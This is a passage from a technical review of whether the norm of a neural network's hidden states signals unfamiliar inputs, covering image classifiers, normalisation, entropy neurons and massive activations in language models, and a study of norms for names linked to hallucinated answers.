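| ResNet50 | ImageNet | second to last | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | last | 27.6% | 53.5% |
| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet | last | 35.6% | 49.4% |

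FeatureNorm roughly halved the error rate for WRN28 and VGG16. But it chose the last block for VGG16 and MobileNetV3, so avoiding that block can't explain those gains.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that the last block's norm was the problem in the CIFAR-10 networks. Yu and colleagues replaced it with the chosen block's norm and recomputed the output scores. In the ResNet18, this lowered the FPR95 of the highest probability from 51% to 36%, and that of ODIN, a refined version of the highest probability, from 29% to 16%. FeatureNorm alone had an FPR95 of 26%, so the norm worked best in that network when combined with the direction of the hidden state.

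Even with a well-chosen block, the norm partly measures how visually complex a picture is. Early blocks respond to edges, so a detailed picture of an unfamiliar scene can have a larger norm there than a familiar picture. The unfamiliar picture's norm falls in later blocks, which respond to objects, but a shallow network may have too few of these blocks. Plain pictures, such as house numbers, have small norms in every block except the last. In the ResNet18, FeatureNorm accepted only 7% of house numbers as familiar, but it accepted 63% of the scenes in Places365, compared with 44% for an ordinary output score. Familiar pictures of poor quality also tended to have small norms.

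### A few units that respond too strongly

In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) started from an observation that seems to contradict the small-norm account. They recorded the average activation of each unit in the last hidden state of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For ImageNet pictures, the averages were nearly the same for all units. For unfamiliar pictures, they varied much more, and a few units had very high averages. These units can raise a logit enough to make the network confident about a picture of something it has never learned.

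Their remedy is to cap every activation:

new activation = the smaller of the old activation and c

The cap c was set at 1.0 so that 90% of activations on familiar pictures fell below it. The energy score combines all the logits into one number, which is higher when the logits are larger. Capping the activations lowered this score's average FPR95 on four unfamiliar collections from 58% to 31%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 75.1% to 73.8%. A much lower cap removed useful activity as well. When only 10% of familiar activations were below the cap, the AUROC fell to 0.58 and accuracy to about 1%.

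A hidden state can have a few oversized activations and still have a small norm. In an invented example with eight units, a familiar picture produces an activation of 1 in every unit, while an unfamiliar one produces 4 in one unit and 0.25 in each of the other seven.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 8 | 5.75 |
| L2 norm | 2.83 | 4.05 |
| L1 norm with a cap of 1 | 8 | 2.75 |
| L2 norm with a cap of 1 | 2.83 | 1.20 |

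The unfamiliar picture has less total activity (a smaller L1 norm) than the familiar one, as the small-norm account predicts, but its L2 norm is larger because squaring gives more weight to its one oversized unit. After capping, both norms are smaller for the unfamiliar picture, and the gap in the L1 norm is wider than before.

Averaging may explain part of the remaining tension with Park and colleagues' finding that familiar pictures activate fewer units. ImageNet's 1,000 classes rely on different units, so the units' average activations across ImageNet can be nearly equal even if each picture strongly activates only a few. A collection of mostly plants and animals may keep activating the same units, which would then have high averages.

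Sun and colleagues attribute the oversized activations partly to batch normalisation. During training, this step subtracts each unit's average and divides by its standard deviation, and the network later reuses the training values for every new picture. Suppose a unit had an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in training. If unfamiliar pictures produce an average activation of 4 in that unit, normalisation turns a typical value for them into (4 − 2) ÷ 0.5 = 4, which is four standard deviations above the training average.

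To test this, they recomputed batch normalisation's averages and standard deviations on a batch of unfamiliar pictures. The oversized activations disappeared, and the AUROC for one collection rose from 0.90 to 0.996, compared with 0.96 when the activations were capped instead. A working detector couldn't use this fix, because it requires knowing in advance which pictures are unfamiliar. Batch normalisation can't be the whole cause, since networks with two other kinds of normalisation had similarly irregular activations and also benefited from the cap.

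Yu and colleagues think batch normalisation also explains the large norms in the last block of their ResNets. When they moved batch normalisation to the start of each block in a ResNet18, FeatureNorm's average FPR95 fell from 26% to 21%, and its FPR95 on Places365 fell from 63% to 49%.

Later tests show that capping doesn't work in every network. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, it raised the energy score's FPR95 from 54% to 99% for VGG16, and familiar pictures then tended to get the lower scores (AUROC 0.39). The cap also failed on a ResNet-50 that Müller and Hein tested in *Mahalanobis++*. This network had the same architecture as Sun and colleagues' but classified more accurately (80.9%). Its energy score was already a poor detector, with an average FPR95 of 96%, and the cap raised that to 99%. The pattern of oversized activations that Sun and colleagues exploited therefore depends on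 a network's training as well as its architecture.

### Larger inputs

A network's confidence also depends on the size of its input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input to a ReLU network by ever larger numbers makes the network's confidence in some class approach 100%.

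A ReLU network computes a linear function of its input plus constants for each on/off pattern of its units, and it has finitely many patterns. If an input keeps growing in the same direction, the pattern eventually stops changing, and each logit then changes at a constant rate. The class whose logit rises fastest gains a growing lead. Suppose the dog logit is 2 × α and the truck logit is α, where α is the scaling factor. The gap between them is α, and the softmax gives "dog" a probability of 73% at α = 1, 95% at α = 3 and 99.9% at α = 7. This holds unless two classes have logits that change in exactly the same way, which rarely happens in a normally trained network.

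The theorem is about confidence, but it also implies that an input scaled up far enough will have a large norm, however unfamiliar it is. The network computes its logits from the last hidden state with fixed weights, so the gap between two logits can grow without limit only if the norm of that hidden state does too.

This doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues' account of shrinking hidden states. In the earlier example, the first layer's output had a length of 3 for the unfamiliar input (3, 4) and 5 for the familiar input. Multiplying the unfamiliar input by ten, to (30, 40), would raise its output length to 30. The main observation in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) has the same restriction to inputs of limited size. It is that the hidden states of unfamiliar inputs cluster around one point. Huang, Li and colleagues estimate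 this point from random noise and use the distance to it as their score. A norm is the distance to zero, so it would give a similar ranking only if the cluster lies near zero.

Hein and colleagues tried the scaling on images of random noise. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so most of the scaled images weren't valid, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real images. But when they brought the pixel values back into range, the networks still had confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of the images.

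They also trained networks to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise confidence as much as possible. For CIFAR-10, this reduced the share of overconfident predictions on the valid images from 99.9% to 3.4%, but large enough scaling still produced high confidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) shows how to prevent this by adding a class that dominates the others far from the training data.

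Language models are less exposed to this problem. Each token always starts as the same vector, so a user can't scale up that vector the way they can brighten an image.

### Training and the Mahalanobis distance

Müller and Hein's main subject is the Mahalanobis distance, which had worked very well as a detector for some ImageNet models and badly for others that classify equally well. The distance from a class average counts a deviation for less in directions where the training pictures vary a lot:

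distance = sum over directions of (deviation from the class average)² ÷ variance

If a hidden state deviates by 2 in a direction with a variance of 4, and by 1 in a direction with a variance of 1, the distance is 4/4 + 1/1 = 2. The detector computes this distance for every class and marks the picture as unfamiliar if the smallest one is large. It uses the same variances for all classes and assumes that each class's hidden states follow a normal distribution.

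Under that assumption, the norms within a class would be similar, because the random deviations in a vector with a thousand entries largely average out. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer (which processes an image in pieces), the norms varied far more than this, both within and between classes.

Müller and Hein showed how much the norm matters by changing it alone. They multiplied the model's hidden states for unfamiliar pictures by a constant and left those for familiar pictures unchanged. The unfamiliar pictures came from NINCO, a dataset whose makers had screened out objects from ImageNet's classes. The detector rejected every unfamiliar picture when they doubled the norms and accepted every one when they halved them. It accepted them even when the constant was zero, which removes all information about the picture.

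A small norm makes a picture score as familiar on the Mahalanobis detector, although a norm-based detector would count it as a sign of unfamiliarity. The variance along the direction of the class mean helps explain why. Suppose a class has an average norm of 10. If the variance is 4, a zero vector has a distance of 100/4 = 25. If the variance is 25, the distance falls to 100/25 = 4, and the zero vector no longer looks unusual.

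The same weakness affects very simple images. A black or single-coloured image activates few features and often produces a small norm. On 17 kinds of synthetic image that should be easy to reject, the detector failed on 10 with SwinV2-B and on 14 with a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images with captions.

To fix this, Müller and Hein divide every hidden state by its L2 norm before computing the averages, variances and distances. This gives each hidden state a length of 1, so the detector uses only its direction. With this change, the detector no longer failed on any of the 17 kinds of synthetic image for either model. Across 44 models and five collections of unfamiliar images, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it improved for 41 of the models. On average, the detector still accepts about a third of unfamiliar images.

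Norms can behave differently in models that share an architecture. The table shows four vision transformers, all ViT-B16, that were trained differently. The misfit measures how far the variances of individual classes differ from the shared ones, so lower is better. The last two columns give the FPR95 on NINCO.

| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Misfit before dividing | Misfit after dividing | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
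|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| augreg | 84.5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| augreg2 | 85.1% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| MIIL | 84.3% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 56.2% | 35.4% |
| CLIP | 86.2% | 0.17 | 0.08 | 57.2% | 35.8% |

The augreg model's training used a carefully tuned mix of image alterations and other measures against overfitting. Its norms varied little, and dividing by them made detection slightly worse. The augreg2 model started from the same pretrained network, but its final training used a different learning rate and different image alterations. It was slightly more accurate than augreg, but its norms varied widely and its FPR95 was more than twice as high. Müller and Hein don't know why augreg's training keeps the norms so even.

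### Unfamiliar pictures with larger norms

Müller and Hein also found that unfamiliar pictures often don't have smaller norms on average. In a range of models, with and without pretraining on a larger collection, the NINCO pictures tended to have larger norms than ImageNet pictures, while random noise and other synthetic images tended to have smaller ones. No single threshold could handle both, because rejecting small norms would let through many of the unfamiliar photographs, and rejecting large norms would let through the noise.

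Müller and Hein argue that Park and colleagues found smaller norms mainly because they used simple networks and trained them for unusually long. This fits Park and colleagues' theorem, in which the norm approaches a class score only as training aligns the units with the classes. However, Müller and Hein compared the distributions of norms and didn't test the negative-aware norm as a detector, so it is unclear how much accuracy it would lose on these models.

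An exceptionally large norm can also make a familiar picture, such as a clear photo of a cat, look unusual. To prevent this, the method in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* divides out the norm before estimating how typical a hidden state is. The method still wasn't reliable for every kind of unfamiliar picture. With a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on textures but only 0.72 on scenes from the Places collection, where the capped energy score reached 0.92.

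### Removing the norm during training

Müller and Hein divide out the norm in a model that has already been trained. Others did so during training, and *Mahalanobis++* summarises their work. In 2023, Haas, Yolland and Rabus reported that dividing by the L2 norm both in training and in use improved the detection of unfamiliar images. In 2024, they and, separately, Regmi and colleagues proposed a method that uses the norm as the signal. The network learns to classify from hidden states scaled to length 1, and the detector uses the length each hidden state had before scaling.

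The norm of a hidden state may be informative even when the classifier uses only the state's direction. Ordinary training rewards longer hidden states, but extra length brings no benefit with this kind of classifier. The norm may then depend more on how strongly the picture activates the features the network has learned. This explanation is plausible but not established. A language model is in a somewhat similar position because of its final normalisation.

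### Detector rankings across training schemes

With so many dependencies, the best detector probably differs from model to model. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on small and medium-sized image collections. It tested a convolutional network, VGG-13, trained in three ways, and a vision transformer adapted from a pretrained one. It grouped the unfamiliar collections into near, middle and far by how much their content differed from the training data.

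Scores based on the output probabilities were best at telling right answers from wrong ones on familiar pictures, with both architectures. In VGG-13, the energy score and the highest logit did best most consistently on near collections. For far collections, the best scores compared a hidden state with the class averages, the boundaries between classes or its nearest training examples. There, scores that ignore the norm tended to replace logit scores that depend on it.

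In the vision transformers, many of the scores that best detected unfamiliar pictures were reconstruction and residual scores. These approximate a hidden state using only the directions in which the training pictures vary most, then measure what is left over. The size of this residual is a norm, but of only one part of the hidden state, and a large value, not a small one, indicates an unfamiliar picture. None of the 22 scores was the norm of the whole hidden state, so the study doesn't show where that would have ranked.

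Dividing by the norm improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of the comparisons with VGG-13 and 61% of those with vision transformers. The improved distance was still rarely among the best scores on the smaller collections, but on ImageNet it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other. The unmodified distance was the best in 6%.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite a study by Krumpl and colleagues that tested at least 21 detectors on 56 models with the same ResNet-50 architecture but different training. No detector was best for all the models. Average detection improved with classification accuracy up to the level reached by the original training recipe, then fell slightly for newer recipes that raise accuracy further through strong regularisation. The ResNet-50 on which capping failed also had higher accuracy but poor detection.

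If the best detector depends on the model, predicting which one to use without collecting unfamiliar pictures would help. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to do this with eight measurements of neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's hidden states to bunch tightly around their class averages as those averages align with the classifier's weights. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks, then used it to recommend about eight of 22 detection scores for each of a set of ResNet-18 networks. The gap between the best recommended score and the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single choice. But on 47 ImageNet models and on vision transformers, a random list of the same length did about as well. For models with self-supervised pretraining, which uses no category labels, the predictor failed on collections far from the training data.

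## What does a language model's normalisation do to the norm?

In an image classifier, lengthening the last hidden state without changing its direction gives larger logits and more confidence. A language model normalises the last hidden state before computing the logits, so doubling the state's length doesn't change the logits.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Language models mostly use one of two kinds of normalisation. The older one, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned number, called a gain, and adds a learned constant. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the subtraction was unnecessary. They proposed RMSNorm, which leaves it out. It worked about as well in their tests and cut running time by 7% to 64%. For a hidden state *x*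 with *n* entries:

RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) ÷ n + ε)

new entry = gain × old entry ÷ RMS(x)

The constant ε (epsilon) prevents division by zero. The code in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) sets it to 0.000001 by default. Apart from ε, the RMS is the L2 norm divided by √n, so RMSNorm removes the quantity that a norm-based detector measures.

The hidden state (3, 4) has an RMS of √(25 ÷ 2) = 3.54, so with both gains equal to 1, the output is (0.85, 1.13). Multiplying the hidden state by ten gives (30, 40), with an RMS of 35.4 and the same output. The logits and probabilities are therefore the same too. Epsilon makes a difference of about four parts in 100 million here, and would matter only if the entries were around a thousandth or smaller. LayerNorm also cancels the factor of ten, because the standard deviation grows tenfold too.

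With gains of 1, every output of RMSNorm has a length of almost exactly √n. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows that with other gains, the outputs lie on an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) whose shape depends only on the gains. Any variation in the norm after this step therefore comes from the hidden state's direction, not its original length.

The fixed length also limits the size of the logits, so a growing hidden state can't push confidence towards 100% the way it can in Hein and colleagues' ReLU networks.

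### Entropy neurons

The norm can still affect confidence because normalisation divides by the length of the whole vector, including any part that has little or no influence on the logits. The model computes the logits by multiplying the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token, and some directions in the hidden state barely change any logit.

Suppose the gap between two competing tokens' logits equals the relevant component of the hidden state after normalisation. The rest of the hidden state is at right angles to this component, and the unembedding matrix maps it to zero. Suppose also that normalisation gives every vector a length of 3, as RMSNorm does when vectors have nine entries and all gains are 1.

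| Relevant part | Ignored part | Total length | Logit gap after normalisation | Probability of the leading token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 × 3/5 = 1.8 | 86% |
| 30 | 40 | 50 | 30 × 3/50 = 1.8 | 86% |

Adding the ignored part makes the hidden state longer and the model less confident, which is the opposite of what happens in a classifier. Making the whole hidden state ten times longer changes nothing, because confidence depends on the relevant part's share of the total length.

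Some neurons in real models appear to work this way. A neuron is a unit in the middle of a feed-forward network that adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons with large weights, since training penalises large weights and should keep them only where they help. One such neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model, had less effect on the differences between logits than any other neuron in the model.

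When Gurnee and colleagues forced this neuron to higher activations, the LayerNorm divisor rose sharply and the logits moved closer together. The output's entropy increased, while the correct token mostly kept its rank. They called the neuron an entropy neuron. Another neuron, one layer earlier, adds a vector in nearly the opposite direction and had the opposite effect. They warned that forcing an activation doesn't show what the neuron does on ordinary text. In some cases, a higher activation lowered the entropy.

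*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied entropy neurons at their natural activations. GPT-2 Small's hidden states have 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in that space have almost no effect on the logits. The entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions.

To measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through normalisation, they replaced its activation with its average over a sample of web text and recorded the change in the model's loss, which is the total effect. They then repeated the replacement with the LayerNorm divisor held at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect on the logits.

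share due to normalisation = 1 − direct effect ÷ total effect

If the loss changed by 0.05 in total but by only 0.01 with the divisor held fixed (the direct effect), normalisation would account for 80% of the total effect. The direct effect was about equal to the total for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but much smaller than the total for six entropy neurons.

The strength of the mechanism varies between models. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout, which switches off random units during training, is part of the reason. In a small Pythia model trained with dropout, the unembedding matrix came closer to cancelling out certain directions than it did in an otherwise identical model trained without dropout.

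The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model's top prediction is right, but prevents a very large loss when the model is confidently wrong. Its effect was especially clear when Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens twice. Entropy fell on the second pass because the model could copy from the first, and the neuron became more active. Holding the neuron's activation at its first-pass average lowered the entropy by up to a further 70%.

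The neuron was therefore most active where the model was already confident. Adding its vector to a given hidden state lowers confidence, but across different inputs, a confident prediction could still have a larger norm than an uncertain one. This makes the last layer's norm an unreliable guide to confidence, even in a model with strong entropy neurons.

Entropy neurons also seem to do more than adjust confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) removed them from four models, including Llama-3-8B, and the models then relied less on what they had learned in training and copied more from the prompt. These neurons also don't explain every change in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly the same entropy neurons in models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, although that training is known to change their confidence. Stolfo and colleagues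 studied next-token prediction and left question answering to future work, so their results don't show whether the neurons respond to missing knowledge.

### Models without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through normalisation, removing it should disable them. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed normalisation from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced one LayerNorm at a time with a version that divides by a fixed number, and kept training the model so that it could adapt. On text filtered to remove unfamiliar characters, the final loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model.

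In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of the top three entropy neurons with their averages lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only about 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, the same neurons still had large weights and still wrote mostly to the ignored directions, but replacing their activations changed neither entropy nor loss. Their effect was also weaker in a control model that received extra training but kept LayerNorm, so the training explains part of the decline but not why the effect disappeared completely. In the original GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four, removing the top three entropy neurons moved the model's confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

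The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. GPT-2 Medium's average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing the entropy neurons is probably only part of the cause. Disabling the top three in GPT-2 Small's control model lowered its entropy to that of the version without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

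Unfamiliar characters caused a much more extreme failure. On unfiltered text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model. The increase came from three of the 10,000 passages, which contained tabs, page breaks and other tokens or combinations that were missing from the extra training text. The loss on single tokens reached the millions. Baroni and colleagues describe this as overconfidence. The loss was plausibly this large because, without normalisation, the logits can again grow with the hidden state, as they do in Hein and colleagues' image classifiers.

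### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change confidence without relying on normalisation. These token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. This moves the output towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which are the best guess for the next token without any context.

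They studied this mainly in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, because its training text is public. When the model's output had higher entropy, it tended to be closer to the overall token frequencies in that text. Replacing the activations of the token frequency neurons with their averages substantially changed the distance between the output and these frequencies.

This fallback resembles the constant prediction in Kang and colleagues' classifiers, but that prediction appeared as hidden states shrank. In Pythia, specific neurons help to produce the fallback by adding to the hidden state. A long hidden state can still point strongly towards the word frequencies, so the fallback doesn't require a small norm. Stolfo and colleagues related the fallback to the entropy of the output, but didn't test whether unfamiliar names or subjects cause it.

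When one neuron is more active, it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which moves the model's output closer to the word frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that this model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur. So even when a neuron's function is known, the direction of its vector alone isn't enough to tell whether it raises or lowers confidence.

### Growth with depth

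Before the final normalisation, other influences can change the norm far more than familiarity might. One is simply how many layers have already added to the residual stream. Most current language models use a design called pre-norm, in which each attention or feed-forward step reads a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original:

new state = old state + step(normalised old state)

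The model does not normalise the sum itself until the end. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short argument for why the sum's length grows. If the steps add independent vectors of length 1, the expected squared length after *L* steps is *L*, so the length is about √L. After 16 steps it is about 4. If all 16 vectors pointed in the same direction, it would be 16. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), growth can be close to this faster rate early in training, because each step's output tends to point in a similar direction to its input.

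The norm grows across layers at different rates in different trained models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 over the layers it analysed in GPT-2 Small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. A norm of 100 could therefore be large for an early layer and small for a late one, and a threshold set for one model has no meaning in another.

Some designs prevent this growth. Older transformers used post-norm, which normalises the sum after each addition, and *SiameseNorm* (2026) notes that this regulates the size of the hidden state at every depth. A detector that reads the state just after normalisation therefore has little variation in length to measure. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a recent alternative that replaces the plain sum with a weighted average of the earlier outputs. The weights add up to 1, so the result can't be longer than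 the longest of those outputs. Figliolia and Millidge's own design stores the length separately from the direction and uses it to control how spread out the output probabilities are. Findings about norms in ordinary pre-norm models may not apply to any of these designs.

### Massive activations

A few enormous entries, called massive activations, can also dominate the norm. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that the largest entry in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B had a size of 2,622, while the median size was 0.2. In this model, at most four of the roughly 40,000 entries in a short sentence were massive activations, and they always appeared in the same two units.

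Each hidden state in LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 entries. If every entry had a size of 0.2, the L2 norm would be 12.8 and the L1 norm about 819. Changing one entry to 2,622 would raise the L2 norm about 200-fold, to 2,622, and the L1 norm about fourfold, to 3,441. That entry would then make up about three quarters of the L1 norm.

Massive activations barely depend on the text. Across 100 passages, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Replacing the massive activations with their averages left the model's performance essentially unchanged, whereas setting them to zero cut its average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. The model relies on these values, but they act as constants, much like the biases in an image network. Even their small relative variation would hide any effect of familiarity on the other entries in the L2 norm, because 141 is about 11 times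 the length of the vector of 0.2s.

Which tokens have massive activations depends on the model:

| Tokens affected | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token, and the first full stop or line break | LLaMA2-7B |
| First token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

In LLaMA2-70B, even a number such as "2" can have a massive activation when it is part of a date. That activation could distort the norm of a question or answer about a birthday.

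The format of the prompt can also change which token has massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral-7B has them at the first full stop if the prompt begins with ordinary text, but at the model's special start token if the program puts that first. The same question can therefore have very different norms at the same full stop, depending on whether the program added the start token.

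These activations usually appear suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B, they emerge at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that one layer amplifies the affected token to hundreds or thousands of times the level of the others. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the cause to a single entry in the input to one feed-forward network. The token gets massive activations when that entry rises above a threshold in some models or falls below one in others. Near the threshold, a small change in the input could produce a huge change in the norm.

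The first token's norm is a poor measure of familiarity. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that it jumped from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3, close to ten times the norm of other tokens. In the version without LayerNorm, the first token's norm stayed between about 300 and 500. The normalised model can work despite such a large difference because each normalisation step rescales every token separately.

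### Comparisons that remain fair

A norm can indicate familiarity only if the other influences on it are roughly equal. The hidden states being compared should be taken before normalisation, from the same layer of the same model, and from tokens with the same role in the same template, such as the last token of a person's name. For example, one could compare the final token of "Barack Obama" with that of "Brenda Johnston" in "… was born in the city of", with a start token in both prompts or in neither. Comparing the last token of a name with a full stop, or a name at the start of a prompt with one in the middle, could measure massive activations instead.

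Even in this comparison, the norm may depend on a token's position and identity. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the early layers of GPT-2 that respond to how far into the text a token is, and others that respond to one particular word or part of a word. Each of these neurons adds its own vector to the residual stream, which may change the norm. An obscure name may also consist of more tokens, or rarer ones, than a famous name, so a difference in norm could reflect the frequency of the tokens rather than whether the model has learned anything about the person. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing names with the same number of tokens and similar token frequencies, or by including names that share a last token.

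### Why earlier layers may still matter

Normalisation removes the hidden state's length from the input to each step, but the length still affects how far the step's output turns the state. Figliolia and Millidge point out that adding the same vector turns a short vector more than a long one. Suppose two hidden states have the same direction but lengths of 4 and 12. They are identical after normalisation, so the next step adds the same vector to both. If that vector has a length of 3 and is at right angles to them, the shorter state turns by 37° and the longer one by only 14°. The resulting difference in direction can affect the logits.

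Nothing is added after the last layer, so the length has no such effect there. A middle layer is therefore a more plausible place for a useful norm than the end of the network, but this doesn't determine whether familiar names should have longer or shorter hidden states in that layer.

One reason to expect familiar names to produce larger norms is that they may activate more of the features a model has learned. The early layers would then add larger vectors to the residual stream, which would increase its norm. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images produced smaller outputs even in networks with layer normalisation, which is consistent with this idea.

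However, the outputs of different steps can also cancel. If the residual stream holds (4, 0) and a step that recognises the name adds (−3, 1), the new state is (1, 1). Its L2 norm falls from 4 to 1.4, even though the added vector has a norm of 3.2. Park and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle whether the norm follows familiarity either, because it treats all the later layers as a single multiplication, and normalisation between the layers rules that out. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the size of the residual stream as nearly unconstrained in the forward computation of a pre-norm model. Training therefore puts little direct pressure on the norm to follow familiarity, and whether it does so in a particular model and layer has to be measured.

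## Are norms smaller for entities a language model does not know?

Cheang and colleagues made the most direct measurement so far, in a study posted in October 2025. They compared the hidden states of people's names in two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In LLaMA, the norms were about 5% smaller on average than for correct answers when the model answered wrongly without relying on anything it had learned about the person. When it did rely on what it had learned and still answered wrongly, the norms were almost the same as for correct answers.

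### 12,293 questions about people

The questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and covered a person's father, mother, spouse and date of birth. Each was an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". Cheang and colleagues wanted facts with one answer that is easy to check. They left out places, including their own example of Obama's birthplace, because a correct answer could name a city, a state or a country. They also left out citizenship, because a model can often guess it from surface clues.

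The model completed each sentence by choosing the most probable token at each step. A program then compared the completion with Wikidata's answer. Where the two didn't clearly match, another language model judged whether they meant the same thing.

Cheang and colleagues then divided the wrong answers by how much they depended on the name. They blocked attention from the name's tokens, so that the model had to complete something like "The name of the father of … is", and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if the probabilities changed a lot, and an unassociated hallucination if they changed little. They assumed that correct answers depend on the name, so they based the threshold on the average change among those answers.

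| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Both models were wrong on more than 70% of the questions, and about five in six of their errors were unassociated. The correct answers were not divided in the same way. If the threshold is the average for correct answers, some correct answers must fall below it, and a few of those may be lucky guesses about people the model doesn't know.

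### The norm ratios

At each layer, Cheang and colleagues computed the L2 norm of the hidden state at every token of a name and averaged it over the name's tokens. They then compared each kind of error with the correct answers:

norm ratio = average norm for the errors ÷ average norm for correct answers

In LLaMA, the ratio for associated hallucinations was about 0.99. For unassociated ones, it was 0.96 at the first layer and fell to about 0.95 in layers 10 to 15. Mistral had the same pattern, with clearly smaller norms for unassociated hallucinations than for associated ones in the earlier layers.

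This matches Park and colleagues' image classifiers, where unfamiliar inputs also have smaller norms. It means that the norm is related to familiarity rather than factual reliability. When a model wrongly links a famous person to a famous place, the person's name is still familiar to the model, so it has a typical norm.

### Why a ratio of averages is not a detector

Cheang and colleagues don't report an AUROC for the norm alone, and the ratio isn't enough to calculate one, because the AUROC also depends on how much the norm varies between names.

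Suppose that familiar names have an average norm of 100 and unfamiliar names 95, and that both groups follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. Then

AUROC = Φ(gap ÷ (√2 × standard deviation))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. With a standard deviation of 5, this gives Φ(5 ÷ 7.07) = Φ(0.71) = 0.76. The table adds the FPR95.

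| Standard deviation, as a share of the mean | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 20% |
| 5% | 0.76 | 74% |
| 15% | 0.59 | 91% |

The same 5% gap could therefore make the norm an excellent detector or a nearly useless one. To match the AUROC of 0.86 for the answer's probability on unassociated hallucinations in LLaMA, the norms would need a standard deviation of only about 3.3% within each group, which seems unlikely for names that differ in length, language and spelling. For associated hallucinations the gap is only 1%, so even a standard deviation of 5% would give an AUROC of 0.56.

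The large number of questions doesn't make the detector more accurate. With a standard deviation of 15%, a 5% gap in average norm between 7,381 errors and 3,506 correct answers would be about 16 times its standard error. Such a gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance, but the detector would still miss most unfamiliar names.

The gap could also come from a minority of the unfamiliar names. If 90% of them had a norm of about 100, like the familiar names, and the other 10% had a norm of 50, the average would again be 95. The AUROC would be only about 0.55, because the norm would separate just that 10% from the familiar names.

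### Name length and question type

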